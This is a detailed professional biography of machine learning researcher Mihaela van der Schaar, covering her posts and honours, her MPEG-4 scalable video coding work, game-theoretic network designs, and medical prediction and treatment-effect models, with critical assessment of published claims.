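# Mihaela van der Schaar: a professional biography

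## Studies, posts and honours from 1992 to 2026

Mihaela van der Schaar is a machine learning researcher who trained as an electrical engineer and now works mainly on medicine. At the University of Cambridge she holds the John Humphrey Plummer chair, which covers machine learning, AI and medicine, and directs the Cambridge Centre for AI in Medicine (CCAIM), which she founded in 2020. In June 2026 the Francis Crick Institute, a biomedical research institute in London, appointed her Chief AI Scientist. She does that job alongside her work at Cambridge, according to the institute's *Mihaela van der Schaar appointed Crick Chief AI Scientist*.

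Van der Schaar finished her doctorate while working in industry, and she kept her chair in Los Angeles for some years after taking up another in England.

| Years | Institution | Degree or post |
|---|---|---|
| 1992–2001 | Eindhoven University of Technology | BSc and MSc (1996), PhD (2001) |
| 1996–2003 | Philips Research, in the Netherlands and from 1998 in the US | Research scientist, later senior researcher and project leader |
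| 2003 | Columbia University | Adjunct Assistant Professor |
| 2003–2005 | University of California, Davis | Assistant Professor |
| 2005–2021 | University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) | Assistant Professor, Associate Professor (2007), Professor (2010), Chancellor's Professor (2011) |
| 2016–2018 | University of Oxford | Man Professor of Quantitative Finance |
| 2016–2024 | Alan Turing Institute | Turing Fellow |
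| 2018– | University of Cambridge | John Humphrey Plummer Professor; director of CCAIM from 2020 |
| 2026– | Francis Crick Institute | Chief AI Scientist |

### From Eindhoven to Los Angeles

Most of these dates are in a copy of *Prof Mihaela van der Schaar*, a biography by her research group, the van der Schaar Lab. Employers and learned societies confirm many of the dates and correct or qualify a few.

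She studied electrical and computer engineering at Eindhoven, with help from one of the first five scholarships under TEMPUS, a European Union scheme. In *A creative approach to tackling the AI gender imbalance*, van der Schaar recalls being the only woman on a course with 200 men and later joining an American department as its second woman professor.

Jan Biemond and Peter H. N. de With supervised her doctoral thesis, "System and network constrained scalable video compression". Some accounts name only Biemond, but *Mihaela van der Schaar*, her entry in the Mathematics Genealogy Project's online database of researchers and their advisers, lists both. The entry is carelessly compiled. It omits "scalable" from the title and lists only one doctoral student for her, but no other account contradicts it on the supervisors.

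She wrote the thesis while working full-time for Philips Research, the laboratories of the Dutch electronics company, as she recalled in the IEEE Signal Processing Society's *Series to Highlight Women in Signal Processing* (2021). From 1999 she also represented Philips at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), where she led several of the groups that wrote MPEG-4, a standard for compressing audio and video. Philips gave her its "Make a Difference" award in 2002. The ISO gave her two awards for her MPEG-4 work, in 2003 and 2004, and a third in 2005 for MPEG-21, a broader framework for multimedia.

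According to an early author biography at the Swedish bookseller Akademibokhandeln, van der Schaar taught at Columbia as an adjunct from January to September 2003. She left Philips that June, started at UC Davis on 1 July and moved to UCLA on 1 July 2005.

UCLA promoted her quickly and made her a Chancellor's Professor in 2011. The University of California reserves this title for full professors who show unusual academic merit and promise of further scholarship. According to the lab, 3% of the university's full professors hold it. Also in 2011, she founded UCLA's Center for Engineering Economics, Learning, and Networks, which she directed until 2016, and became editor-in-chief of *IEEE Transactions on Multimedia*, serving until 2013.

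She looks back on part of this period as a mistake. In the 2021 interview, she described two changes of field. She first moved from multimedia to game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. She found it hard to get people interested in the work and began to doubt that it would do society much good, but she continued because she did not want to waste the time and resources she had put in. Her second move, to machine learning for healthcare, went well from the start. UCLA seems to view her game theory work more favourably than she does. Seven of the ten notable publications on UCLA Samueli's *Mihaela van der Schaar*, her page at the university's engineering school, concern games, reputation or exchange, and all seven date from 2012 to 2015.

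UCLA now lists her as professor emeritus, a title for professors who have retired from their posts, though some reference works say she is still on the faculty. Only the lab gives the year 2021, but it is plausible because the interview from June of that year still gave her title as Chancellor's Professor.

### Oxford, Cambridge and the Crick

In 2016 Oxford appointed her Man Professor of Quantitative Finance. The chair is named after Man Group, an investment company whose charitable trust gave £3.3 million in 2007 to fund it in perpetuity, according to the trade publication Hedgeweek. Van der Schaar worked at the Oxford-Man Institute, a centre for machine learning and data analytics in finance that had recently joined the university's Department of Engineering Science. Hedgeweek credited her with an international reputation in quantitative finance, which is hard to reconcile with her publications.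 The closest papers on UCLA's list, published in the journal *Economic Theory*, are about reputation, repeated games and a form of money for online exchange, not securities or trading.

According to her University of Cambridge profile, the Royal Society offered van der Schaar a Wolfson Research Merit Award in 2016, but she declined it in favour of the Oxford chair.

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, made her a Turing Fellow in the same year. Turing Fellows are academics who join in the institute's research while keeping their university jobs. The lab's biography is inconsistent about whether she still is one. The summary at the top gives 2024 as the end of the fellowship, while the timeline further down lists it as continuing to the present. EIP's *Mihaela van der Schaar*, a speaker profile for an event in 2025, also gives 2024, but its wording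 is so close to the lab's that it hardly counts as separate evidence. The University of Cambridge was still calling her a Fellow of the institute when it announced her election to the Royal Society in 2024. Most likely the fellowship ended later that year and nobody updated the timeline.

Cambridge elected her to her present chair with effect from 1 October 2018. The notice appeared in the university's official journal, the Cambridge University Reporter (*Elections, appointments, and grants of title*, 2018). The chair is named after John Humphrey Plummer, an estate agent and property developer in the seaside town of Southport. The Cambridge University Library knows of no connection between him and the university. He left it money to promote education in chemistry, biochemistry, physical science "or allied subjects", and Cambridge accepted the bequest in 1929. Two years later a court approved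 a scheme for running the trust, which is described in the Reporter's *Report of the Council on the John Humphrey Plummer Foundation* (2006). Whenever a Plummer professorship falls vacant, the university's General Board must consult four trustees, who can also fix the stipend. The foundation supports several chairs in different subjects, including hers in machine learning.

The chair spans the Department of Applied Mathematics and Theoretical Physics, the Department of Engineering and a third department, which is Public Health according to the lab and Medicine according to the university's 2024 announcement.

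Outside the university, she co-chaired the expert panel on AI and robotics for the 2018 Topol Review, which looked at how the National Health Service should prepare its staff for digital technology. Her lab describes her as co-director, from 2019, of the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems (ELLIS), a network of AI researchers. ELLIS Cambridge's *Mihaela van der Schaar* lists her only as a member of the ELLIS society, so the co-director title is less certain. Amsterdam University Medical Center made her Spinoza Guest Professor in 2025.

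Her most recent appointment is at the Crick. She works with researchers at the institute and its partner universities on how AI can deepen the understanding of biology, and she helps plan the institute's development in the field.

### Fellowships and prizes

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is the main professional body in the field where van der Schaar started. Its board of directors elevates Senior Members to the grade of Fellow for exceptional accomplishment, choosing no more than one in a thousand of the voting members each year. In 2010 the board elevated 309 people, according to the IEEE (2010).

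Biographies date van der Schaar's election as an IEEE Fellow to either 2009 or 2010, and both are right in a sense, because the IEEE chose her in 2009 and the grade took effect on 1 January 2010. The IEEE Signal Processing Society's *38 SPS Members Elevated to IEEE Fellow* (2010) lists her among the members who held the grade as of that date. The same notice gives 1 March 2010 as the deadline for nominations to the class of 2011, so the IEEE evidently selects each class the year before.

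In 2024 the Fellows of the Royal Society, the United Kingdom's national academy of sciences, elected more than 90 new Fellows, including van der Schaar. In her statement for the University of Cambridge's *Cambridge engineers among new Fellows announced by the Royal Society*, she said her family and her past and present students should share the honour, and thanked UCLA, Oxford and Cambridge for their support.

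Her prizes follow her changes of field fairly closely. In December 2004, while she was at Davis, the National Science Foundation, a US government agency that funds research, gave her a CAREER award, which goes to promising junior faculty. IBM gave her Faculty Awards in 2005, 2007 and 2008, and its research division gave her an Exploratory Stream Analytics Innovation Award in 2008. The Okawa Foundation honoured her in 2006. The dates of these awards in the lab's own list and in UCLA's run from 2004 to 2008, so the lab's biography and her Cambridge profile are wrong to place them all in a single academic year.

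Van der Schaar won the Darlington Award, a best-paper prize from the IEEE Circuits and Systems Society, in 2011. Her later prizes are mostly medical. In 2018 Cambridge gave her its Oon Prize on Preventative Medicine and elected her to the Plummer chair. In 2019 she received the title of "Star in Computer Networking and Communications" from N²Women, a community of researchers in those fields. The *Journal of the American College of Radiology* gave its "Best of 2020" award to an article of hers on machine learning for mammography, and she received the Johann Anton Merck Award in 2024.

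### The Nesta ranking

In 2019, *Gender Diversity in AI Research*, a study by the British innovation foundation Nesta, ranked van der Schaar first among women working in Britain by number of AI papers published. Many profiles wrongly say that Nesta identified her as the most-cited woman in AI research in the UK.

The phrase "most-cited" goes back to Nesta's *How gender diverse is the workforce of AI research?*, a blog post about the study by Konstantinos Stathoulopoulos and Hannah Owen, who use it once in passing. The same post ranks the leading women worldwide, including van der Schaar, by number of AI publications, and Nesta's press release also refers to publications. The researchers collected citation counts to test whether papers with a larger share of female authors attract more citations, but they published no ranking of individuals by citations. "Most-cited" looks like a slip in the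 blog post that later biographers adopted. Cambridge repeated it in 2024 and attributed it to the report. ELLIS Cambridge and the note under van der Schaar's own article on the gender imbalance correctly refer to publications.

Nesta's study supports only the claim that van der Schaar had more AI papers on arXiv than any other woman in Britain whom its method could identify. ArXiv is a website where researchers post papers, often before peer review, and Nesta used a copy of its data taken in March 2019. Nesta's software marked a paper as AI if the abstract contained any of about 2,250 keywords, which produced 74,407 papers. In a check against arXiv's own machine learning category, the method caught about three-quarters of the papers it should have. The researchers then inferred each author's gender from the name and discarded the uncertain cases. The count would miss most of the work of a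 woman who published mainly in journals and did not post her papers online.

In the press release, van der Schaar said that she had begun working in AI in 2003 but that the field had recognised much of her early work only recently. She thought this was partly because she is a woman.

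## Video streaming at Philips and shared networks at UCLA

When van der Schaar began representing Philips at the ISO in 1999, anyone sending video over the internet had to deal with connections of very different speeds. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2002), in *Seamless Switching of Scalable Video Bitstreams for Efficient Streaming*, put the range at below 64 kilobits to well above 1 megabit per second, and a connection's speed could change while a film was playing. Compressing video takes a lot of computation, so a server could not re-encode a film for every viewer. It normally stored files that had been compressed before anyone knew what connections they would travel over.

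One solution is scalable video coding, in which the encoder compresses the film once, and the server can drop part of the data to send a lower-quality version. Earlier layered schemes had layers of fixed sizes, so a connection slightly too slow for the next layer could not use its spare capacity. Fine-granular scalability (FGS), the form adopted in MPEG-4, has one base layer and one enhancement layer, and the server can cut the enhancement layer at any point.

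### How FGS works

Radha, van der Schaar and Chen described the method in *The MPEG-4 Fine-Grained Scalable Video Coding Method for Multimedia Streaming over IP* (2001). The encoder first makes the base layer, at a rate low enough for the slowest connection it has to serve. It predicts each frame from the one before, shifting blocks of the picture to follow movement, and keeps only the difference between the prediction and the actual frame. It then turns each small block of differences into coefficients, numbers that give the strength of patterns ranging from smooth shading to fine detail, and rounds them coarsely, which removes most of the data and most of the detail.

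The enhancement layer restores that detail. The encoder works out what the rounding removed, called the residual, and writes each residual coefficient as a binary number. It sends the most significant bit of every coefficient in the frame, then the next bit of each, and so on. Each of these sets of bits is a bit plane. Because the early planes carry the largest corrections, the server can stop anywhere, even halfway through a plane, and everything already sent still improves the picture.

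A residual coefficient of 15, for example, is 1111 in binary. After one plane, the decoder can only narrow the value to between 8 and 15. Under the 2001 paper's rule, it adds a quarter of the current step to the lowest possible value, which gives 8 + 2 = 10.

| Planes received | Bits known | Possible values | Value the decoder uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 8 to 15 | 10 |
| 2 | 11 | 12 to 15 | 13 |
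| 3 | 111 | 14 or 15 | 14.5 |
| 4 | 1111 | 15 | 15 |

Adding a quarter rather than a half makes sense because small coefficients are more common than large ones, so the true value is more likely to be near the bottom of the range. Fifteen is an unfavorable case because it is at the very top, but the error still falls from 5 to 2 to 0.5 to 0.

### The cost in picture quality

The three authors tested FGS on clips including "Stefan" and "Flying", at 10 frames a second and at rates from 100 kilobits to 1 megabit per second. One compressed file had to work across that tenfold range. A non-scalable file, made for a single speed, looks better at that speed.

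FGS may lose about 3 decibels against non-scalable coding at the same bit rate, according to Wu, Li and colleagues in *Macroblock-Based Progressive Fine Granularity Scalable Video Coding*. That is roughly twice the mean squared error in the picture. Narroschke reported in *Improving the Coding Efficiency of MPEG-4 FGS by Using Hybrid Coding* that FGS needed about 80% more bit rate in the enhancement layer to match the quality of non-scalable coding.

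FGS loses efficiency because it was designed to predict each frame only from the base layer of the previous one, the blurry version that every viewer is sure to have. A sharper reference would give better predictions and leave less data to send. But a viewer whose connection had dropped part of the enhancement layer would not have that sharper picture. Their decoder would then predict from the wrong image, and the error would carry over from frame to frame until the next frame coded without prediction. Engineers call this problem drift, and FGS avoids it entirely.

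Rivals tried to recover some of the lost efficiency. Wu and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft Research Asia, let parts of the picture use the sharper reference while the encoder estimated the worst drift that could result. This gained up to 2.3 decibels over FGS at moderate and high rates. Narroschke's two variants cut the extra data from 80% to 50% and 20%, but their decoders needed 51% and 156% more computation than a non-scalable decoder. The FGS decoder needed only 18% more.

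This was not enough for FGS to win the market. By 2002 Sun and colleagues, also largely from Microsoft Research, were calling low coding efficiency the "vital disadvantage" that kept it from wide use. They were not neutral, since they were promoting a competing design, but the measurements from Hannover support their judgment. They noted that many commercial systems instead stored several non-scalable versions of each video and switched between them as the connection changed. They considered this coarse and sluggish, because it offered only a few quality levels and could switch only at certain frames. Streaming services adopted it anyway, as storage became cheap and the method required little work from the server. In HTTP Live Streaming and DASH, the formats that later became usual, the player fetches a few seconds of video at a time and picks each piece from one of several ready-made versions.

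### Credit for streaming video

According to her University of Cambridge profile, van der Schaar developed "the first practical algorithm for streaming video" and its theoretical foundations while at Philips. As worded, this is wrong, because RealNetworks was already selling video streaming software in 1997, two years before she joined the standards work.

The claim is also too strong if "streaming video" is read as FGS. The 2001 paper, of which she is the second author, credits the original framework to earlier work. Hayder Radha and three colleagues wrote an earlier Philips paper, *Scalable Internet Video Using MPEG-4* (1999), without her. The idea of sending coefficients by bit plane did not start with her either. Narroschke's references include a proposal for it that Weiping Li and others submitted to the MPEG group in October 1997. Li also wrote the general account of the method for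 the engineering literature, *Overview of Fine Granularity Scalability in MPEG-4 Video Standard* (2001).

Her own part is easier to see in the hybrid of FGS and temporal scalability that she published with Radha in 2001. Temporal scalability adds frames rather than detail, so the hybrid lets a server with spare capacity choose between sharper pictures and smoother motion. This matters most for fast-moving scenes at low rates, where 10 sharp frames a second can look worse than 20 softer ones. Li's overview presents FGS combined with temporal scalability as part of the MPEG-4 amendment.

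The rest of her record at Philips is substantial, though sources give different counts. Her Cambridge profile lists 35 US patents and says her work went into an award-winning Philips webcam. An earlier biography, on the publisher's page for a book about MPEG-4 that she wrote with Deepak Turaga and Thomas Stockhammer, lists 22 granted patents and several pending, which is consistent with the later total. The figures for standards work fit less well, probably because of differences in counting. The earlier biography lists more than 50 contributions to MPEG, while the later Cambridge profile lists "45+" contributions to international standards in general. The earlier biography also says she chaired MPEG's group on scalable video coding for MPEG-21 for three years. She could fairly be described as one of several main contributors to a well-designed standard that few streaming services adopted.

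### Users who take too much

FGS adapts one video to whatever capacity the network has left, but it does not determine who gets that capacity. At UCLA, van der Schaar turned to this second problem. The name of her centre there, the Center for Engineering Economics, Learning, and Networks, roughly describes the fields she applied to it.

Each user of a wireless network gains from sending more, but the resulting congestion worsens service for everyone. Park and van der Schaar (2011), in *The Theory of Intervention Games for Resource Sharing in Wireless Communications*, worked through a simple case. Service quality is 12 minus total use, and a user's payoff is quality multiplied by that user's own use. If two users take 3 units each, quality is 6 and each gets 18, which is the best they can do together. But if one keeps to 3, the other does better by taking 4.5, for a payoff of 20.25. When both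 reason this way, they end up at 4 units each, quality falls to 4, and each gets only 16.

Park and van der Schaar's remedy is a device that monitors the network and can send traffic of its own. The network's manager announces in advance that the device will send nothing as long as both users keep to 3, but will interfere if either takes more. If the device can add just 0.51 units of traffic, the best payoff from cheating falls to 18, which is no better than cooperating. Neither user then has a reason to cheat, so the device never has to interfere.

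That rule would punish an honest mistake as harshly as a deliberate grab. The paper therefore also gives a gentler rule, in which the device adds one unit of traffic for every unit by which the two users together exceed 6. Any slip still leaves a user worse off, but a small one does so only slightly. For example, a user who moves from 3 to 4 lowers quality from 6 to 4 and earns 16 instead of 18.

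This assumes that the device can detect exactly what each user does. In a second example, it can measure only whether service quality is high or low, which depends partly on chance. Quality is high 80% of the time if one user takes too much and 65% if both do. If it is high 90% of the time when both hold back, no rule improves on leaving the users alone, because the device would punish too many innocent users. If that figure is 96%, the threat of punishment helps, but the result is still below the ideal because users are occasionally punished when they don't deserve it.

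Park and van der Schaar argue that a manager who charges for use must know how much users value money relative to data, whereas interference acts directly on data rates, which the manager can measure. This is a good argument, but a limited one. They still assume that the manager has complete information about the users, and the paper contains theorems and worked examples but no trials on a real network.

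### Users who refuse to help

In file-sharing networks, by contrast, members provide too little, because uploading a file burdens the sender and benefits only the receiver. In *Designing Practicable Distributed Exchange for Online Communities*, Xu, van der Schaar and Zame (2011) cite a study published in 2000 which found that almost 70% of users on Gnutella, an early file-sharing network, shared nothing. Members are anonymous and rarely meet the same partner twice, so they cannot return favours or retaliate, and no central office keeps records.

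The three authors proposed electronic tokens. A member earns one by helping and spends one to get help. The tokens are worthless in themselves, and people accept them only because others will. Suppose a member loses 1 unit of benefit by helping and gains 3 by receiving help, and a token earned now is sure to buy help in the next period. Helping is then worthwhile if 3 times the weight the member gives to the next period exceeds 1, so the weight must be above one third. It must be higher if the token takes longer to spend, and if the token buys help only after five periods, the weight per period must be above about 0.80.

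In the full model, members meet at random, one asking for help and the other able to give it, and nobody knows how many tokens anyone else holds. A member's best strategy is to ask for help whenever they have a token, and to give help until they hold a certain number of tokens. After that, another token would go unspent for so long that it is not worth the effort of earning it.

The designer of the system chooses how many tokens to issue and what threshold to recommend. With too few tokens, many members cannot pay. With too many, members reach the threshold and stop helping. For a given threshold *K*, the most productive supply is *K*/2 tokens per member. Holdings then spread evenly over the numbers from 0 to *K*, so one member in *K* + 1 has nothing to spend and one in *K* + 1 refuses to help. An exchange needs a partner who can pay and a partner who is willing, and the share of meetings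 that end in help is therefore

(*K* / (*K* + 1))².

A threshold of 3 gives 56%, a threshold of 9 gives 81% and a threshold of 19 gives about 90%.

A high threshold therefore has an advantage, but members will follow it only if they are patient or if the benefit of receiving help is much greater than the cost of giving it. Xu and colleagues proved that as either patience or the ratio of benefit to cost grows, the share of meetings that end in help approaches 100% in a well-chosen system. A badly chosen system can waste most of the gains. In their simulation, fixing the threshold at 3 caused enormous losses except in a narrow range of patience levels. They also found that *K*/2 is not always the best supply, because members must also want to follow the rules. A higher threshold with fewer tokens sometimes does better.

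The paper acknowledges that its model assumes identical members, equally valuable files and transmission without errors. More seriously, it leaves open whether a real population would ever settle into the steady pattern that the results depend on. Until it does, the recommended behaviour is probably not in a member's interest. *When do token systems stabilize?* (2026) studies a related system in which balances can go below zero and the member with the lowest balance provides the next service. Even under this rule, balances can drift apart if one member, or a whole group, gets too few chances to help. One application is to hospitals that exchange matches, where a hospital's balance depends on whether it contributes pairs that are easy or hard to match.

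The token paper helps explain van der Schaar's later doubts about this work. Its mathematics is careful and its advice to designers is concrete, but Napster, its most familiar example, had already closed by 2011.

### From data streams to hospital wards

Alongside the games she worked on stream mining, which means drawing conclusions from data as they arrive, without first storing everything. Her link to IBM in this work was Turaga, her co-author on the MPEG-4 book, who had been at Philips Research in the United States before he moved to IBM's Watson laboratory. UCLA lists a 2010 paper by Raphael Ducasse, Turaga and van der Schaar on how to arrange the steps of a large stream-mining system. The arrangement matters because each step can discard data. If 1,000 items arrive each second, and one filter discards 90% of what it receives while another discards 10%, running the stricter filter first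 leaves 100 items a second for the next one to examine, compared with 900 in the opposite order.

According to Cambridge, she used such methods to detect and forecast road collisions, the popularity of online videos, and supply and demand in electricity grids, and IBM built the methods into its InfoSphere platform. RELEAF (2015), a later algorithm she developed with Cem Tekin, learns which few of the many measurements in such data matter for a decision.

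The heart rate, blood pressure and laboratory results recorded for a hospital patient over hours or days form a stream of this kind, and staff have to notice in time if the patient is getting worse. ForecastICU (2016), which van der Schaar built with Jinsung Yoon, Ahmed Alaa and Scott Hu, learns from earlier patients how measurements develop in those who later go to intensive care and in those who do not. With each measurement from a new patient, it updates its estimate of how likely the patient is to need intensive care, and it alerts staff once the estimate passes a set threshold. A lower threshold gives earlier warnings but more false alarms.

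A follow-up from her group, *Individualized Risk Prognosis for Critical Care Patients* (2017), compared ForecastICU with a newer score and other methods. The comparison used a measure that combines the share of intensive-care admissions a method catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect method would score 1.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| The group's newer risk score | 0.45 |
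| ForecastICU | 0.39 |
| Random forest, a standard machine learning method | 0.36 |
| Recurrent neural network | 0.29 |
| Logistic regression | 0.27 |
| Rothman index, a commercial hospital score | 0.25 |
| MEWS, an early-warning score for wards | 0.18 |

ForecastICU clearly beat the scores made for hospital use, but it was only slightly ahead of a random forest, which any competent analyst could have trained on the same records. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from using machine learning rather than from this particular design. All the methods were also used to predict when doctors would send a patient to intensive care. This is a usable but imperfect stand-in for deterioration, since a doctor may act late or hold a patient back because no bed is free.

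Cambridge says that "a number of hospitals" already use one of her models for patients at risk of sudden deterioration, but it doesn't name the model or the hospitals.

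## Machine learning for medicine at Cambridge

Van der Schaar has kept working on predictions like ForecastICU's since she moved to Cambridge in 2018. Her research group, the van der Schaar Lab, has also taken on the harder problem of working out what a treatment would do for a particular patient. She pursues both through the lab and through CCAIM.

### The lab and the centre

The van der Schaar Lab develops machine learning methods and releases much of its software. The lab's team page from around 2024 lists at least 17 PhD students, and AstraZeneca funded at least six of them. Four of the 17 finished in 2025, according to the lab's *Celebrating our 2025 PhD graduates!* (2025). The lab's *Funding* also lists GSK, Roche, Cancer Research UK, the Cystic Fibrosis Trust, Microsoft Research, the insurer Aviva and the US Office of Naval Research among its supporters.

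Ahmed Alaa, who completed his doctorate under van der Schaar at UCLA in 2019, co-wrote much of the early medical work. He now teaches at Berkeley and the University of California, San Francisco. Three other former students, Ioana Bica, Dan Jarrett and Alexis Bellot, went to DeepMind, according to the van der Schaar Lab.

CCAIM is a wider university centre. AIwire's *New Cambridge Centre to Connect AI, Medicine and UK Life Sciences Sector* (2020) reported that it opened on 11 November 2020 with ten Cambridge researchers, and that AstraZeneca and GSK would support five new PhD studentships a year under a five-year agreement. Its co-director, Andres Floto, treats people with cystic fibrosis at Royal Papworth Hospital, and much of the group's work involves that disease.

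The first agreement was due to end in late 2025. More than a year earlier, the Cambridge Centre for AI in Medicine (2024) announced that AstraZeneca and GSK were renewing their support and that Boehringer Ingelheim was joining them. The University of Cambridge's *Turning science into medicine*, dated July 2025, describes the relaunched centre as a wider consortium of drug companies. Industry still seems to be paying for the centre, though neither announcement gives a sum or an end date.

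### AutoPrognosis

Predicting an illness from hospital records requires a series of technical choices. The analyst has to decide how to fill gaps in the records, how to select or condense the variables, which prediction method to use, and how to calibrate the result so that about 20 in every 100 patients given a 20% risk have the outcome. Each choice affects the others, and few doctors have the training to make them.

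AutoPrognosis, her AutoML system, automatically chooses the methods for each step of building a prediction model. *Prognostication and Risk Factors for Cystic Fibrosis via Automated Machine Learning* (Alaa and van der Schaar, 2018) describes a version with 7 methods for filling in missing data, 14 for processing variables, 20 for prediction and 3 for calibration. These can be combined into 5,880 different pipelines, before anyone adjusts their settings.

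Testing every pipeline would take too long, so the software tries one, uses the result to estimate how well the untried ones would do, and picks the next accordingly. It favours pipelines that look promising but sometimes tries one whose performance is more uncertain. After up to 200 rounds, it combines the best performers, giving more weight to those that did better. If one pipeline with a weight of 0.6 estimates a patient's risk at 30% and another with a weight of 0.4 estimates it at 20%, the combined estimate is 26%. Finally, the software looks for simple rules to explain the predictions to doctors.

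In the cystic fibrosis study, Alaa and van der Schaar applied this to the decision of when to consider a lung transplant. Donor lungs are scarce, and guidelines advised doctors to consider a transplant once a patient's FEV₁, the amount of air they can blow out in one second, fell below 30% of the normal value. The study used the 2012 records of 4,064 adults in the UK's cystic fibrosis registry, with 115 variables for each, to predict who would die or receive a transplant within three years, as 382 of them did.

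They set each method to catch 46% of those patients, about 176 people. The methods differed in how many others they flagged. The false alarms in the table are calculated from the paper's percentages.

| Method | Share of flagged patients who died or had a transplant | False alarms (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| FEV₁ below 30% | 48% | 190 |
| Regression model with 8 risk factors | 56% | 138 |
| AutoPrognosis | 65% | 95 |

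Halving the false alarms is a real improvement on the guideline, but the lead over the regression model is smaller than it looks. Other researchers had built that model on French patients, while AutoPrognosis was trained and tested on patients from the same British registry. On another common measure, the chance that a model ranks a patient who had the outcome above one who did not, AutoPrognosis scored 0.89 and the regression model 0.86. Gradient boosting, a standard machine learning method, scored 0.87 when trained on the British data.

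The group then applied the approach to other diseases. *The promise of automated machine learning* describes a heart disease model built with AutoPrognosis from the records of 423,604 people in UK Biobank, a large health study. Imrie, Cebere and colleagues (2023) released an open-source version, described in *AutoPrognosis 2.0*. By 2025 the group had moved on to AutoCATE, which automates the estimation of treatment effects.

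### Breast cancer

Doctors must judge whether further treatment after surgery for early breast cancer is worth its side effects, and many consult PREDICT, an online calculator that estimates survival. Van der Schaar's group used automated machine learning to build an alternative, Adjutorium. In 2021 the group compared the two in what it called a "million-patient study", and Adjutorium was better at distinguishing patients with good prospects from those with poor ones.

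New drugs had greatly improved survival in HER2-positive breast cancer, and Elisa Agostinetto and colleagues found that PREDICT underestimated it. Two years after the earlier comparison, Alaa, Harris and van der Schaar (2023), in *Matters Arising*, confirmed this in British and American registries and reported that Adjutorium's estimates were more accurate. *Reply to: PREDICT underestimates survival of patients with HER2-positive early-stage breast cancer* called the results encouraging, asked for further investigation, and supported a plan to try Adjutorium on patients from ALTTO, a clinical trial in HER2-positive disease.

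PREDICT had problems partly because treatment had changed since its developers fitted it. Adjutorium will have the same problem unless someone keeps retraining it.

### Planning for COVID-19

In spring 2020, British hospitals needed to know how many intensive care beds and ventilators they would require in the coming weeks. Van der Schaar told Omaar in *5 Q's for Mihaela van der Schaar* that her team had adapted Adjutorium for this purpose with NHS Digital, which handled the health service's data, and Public Health England, which supplied patient records with the names removed.

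*CPAS* (Qian, Alaa and van der Schaar, 2020) describes the resulting system. One part forecasts each hospital's COVID-19 admissions over the next 30 days. Because there was little past data to learn from, the researchers started with a standard model of how epidemics spread and corrected it using admissions from 94 hospitals and data on how much people had cut their visits to workplaces, parks and other places. A second part uses AutoPrognosis to estimate each patient's daily chance of entering intensive care, going on a ventilator, dying or going home.

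Together these give the demand for beds. Suppose a hospital admitted 30 patients yesterday and 20 the day before, and that a patient has a 10% chance of moving to intensive care one day after admission and a 5% chance two days after. The unit should expect 30 × 0.10 + 20 × 0.05 = 4 arrivals from these two groups today. Managers could also enter their own assumptions about the effects of a coming lockdown, which no model could have learned from past data, and see how the forecast changed.

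Qian and colleagues report that they deployed the system in individual hospitals and across regions of the UK. They checked its accuracy against data already collected and discussed the need to monitor it in live use. Deployment gave managers the forecasts, but it does not show whether they moved staff or beds because of them, or whether patients did better as a result.

### Accuracy and benefit

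That question also applies to the cystic fibrosis and breast cancer models. A model can rank patients well on old records without helping anyone, because doctors may ignore its predictions or already know what it would predict. To find out whether it helps, researchers would have to compare patients whose doctors use the model with similar patients whose doctors do not. In reviews of medical prediction, simpler statistical models have often done as well as machine learning, and the small differences in performance in the cystic fibrosis study fit that pattern.

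Van der Schaar's group has shown that a good model can perform worse on new patients. In *External validity of machine learning-based prognostic scores for cystic fibrosis*, Qin, Alaa and colleagues (2023) trained AutoPrognosis on 4,610 British adults and tested it on 2,008 Canadians. Its ranking score fell only from 0.91 to 0.88, but a threshold set in Britain was too strict for Canada because the two countries treated the disease differently. Over three years, 4.3% of the Canadians had lung transplants, compared with 1.7% of the British patients. Most of the errors involved patients at moderate risk, for whom a doctor is most likely to want advice.

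The British model scored only 0.33 in Canada on a combined measure of catches and false alarms, similar to the one used for ForecastICU. Qin and colleagues raised this to 0.45 by also referring patients whose FEV₁ was 30% or lower, or 40% or lower after a fall of at least 10 points in three years. They chose these rules after comparing the two registries, so 0.45 is probably optimistic. The first rule is almost the same as the guideline that AutoPrognosis had beaten in Britain.

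The closest thing to a test on current patients seems to be a trial that Floto leads at Royal Papworth. Adults with cystic fibrosis take measurements at home, and software checks these for signs of a lung infection before the patients feel unwell, so that they can start treatment early. *Accelerating the impact of AI in health*, a 2025 prospectus from Cambridge University Health Partners and Innovate Cambridge, describes the trial but gives no results and does not credit the software to van der Schaar's lab.

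According to the same prospectus, red tape and a lack of specialist support stalled several Cambridge tools before they reached routine care. CanRisk, a calculator for breast and ovarian cancer risk from another Cambridge team, did reach routine care. It has regulatory approval, and health workers have used it for nearly 4 million assessments since January 2020. The prospectus has no comparable figures for CCAIM, whose entry is mainly about its aims.

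### From prediction to treatment

Alaa and van der Schaar wrote that, on a waiting list of 100, their cystic fibrosis model would replace 17 patients referred unnecessarily with 17 who "truly needed" a transplant. Their data cannot support this, because the model predicts who will die or receive a transplant rather than who will live longer with new lungs, and some of the sickest patients may be too ill to benefit. Transplants also account for 116 of the 382 outcomes, so the model partly learned which patients doctors were already choosing.

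To choose a treatment, a doctor needs the treatment effect, the difference between a patient's outcome with the treatment and the same patient's outcome without it. Nobody ever observes both. Comparing treated and untreated patients in hospital records can mislead badly, because doctors tend to treat the sickest. Here is an invented example with 200 patients:

| | Treated: deaths | Untreated: deaths |
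|---|---|---|
| Severe illness | 32 of 80 (40%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Mild illness | 1 of 20 (5%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| All patients | 33 of 100 (33%) | 18 of 100 (18%) |

The treatment lowers the death rate in both groups, yet treated patients overall die almost twice as often as untreated ones. A model trained only to predict death could learn to associate treatment with a higher risk of death. That prediction would be correct, but doctors who withheld treatment because of it would cause more deaths.

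Her group designs methods to compare similar patients across many variables at once and estimate how a treatment's effect differs from one patient to another. SyncTwin, which she published with Zhaozhi Qian and others in 2021, does this for measurements taken over time. For each treated patient, it builds a twin from a weighted mixture of untreated patients whose earlier measurements match.

Suppose a patient's cholesterol is 4.0 before treatment and 2.9 a year later. Two untreated patients started at 3.8 and 4.3, and combining 60% of the first value with 40% of the second gives a "twin" that also starts at 4.0. If the untreated patients are at 3.9 and 4.4 after a year, the twin is at 4.1, and the estimated effect of treatment is 2.9 − 4.1 = −1.2. Doctors can check which patients contributed to the twin and how well it matched the treated patient before treatment.

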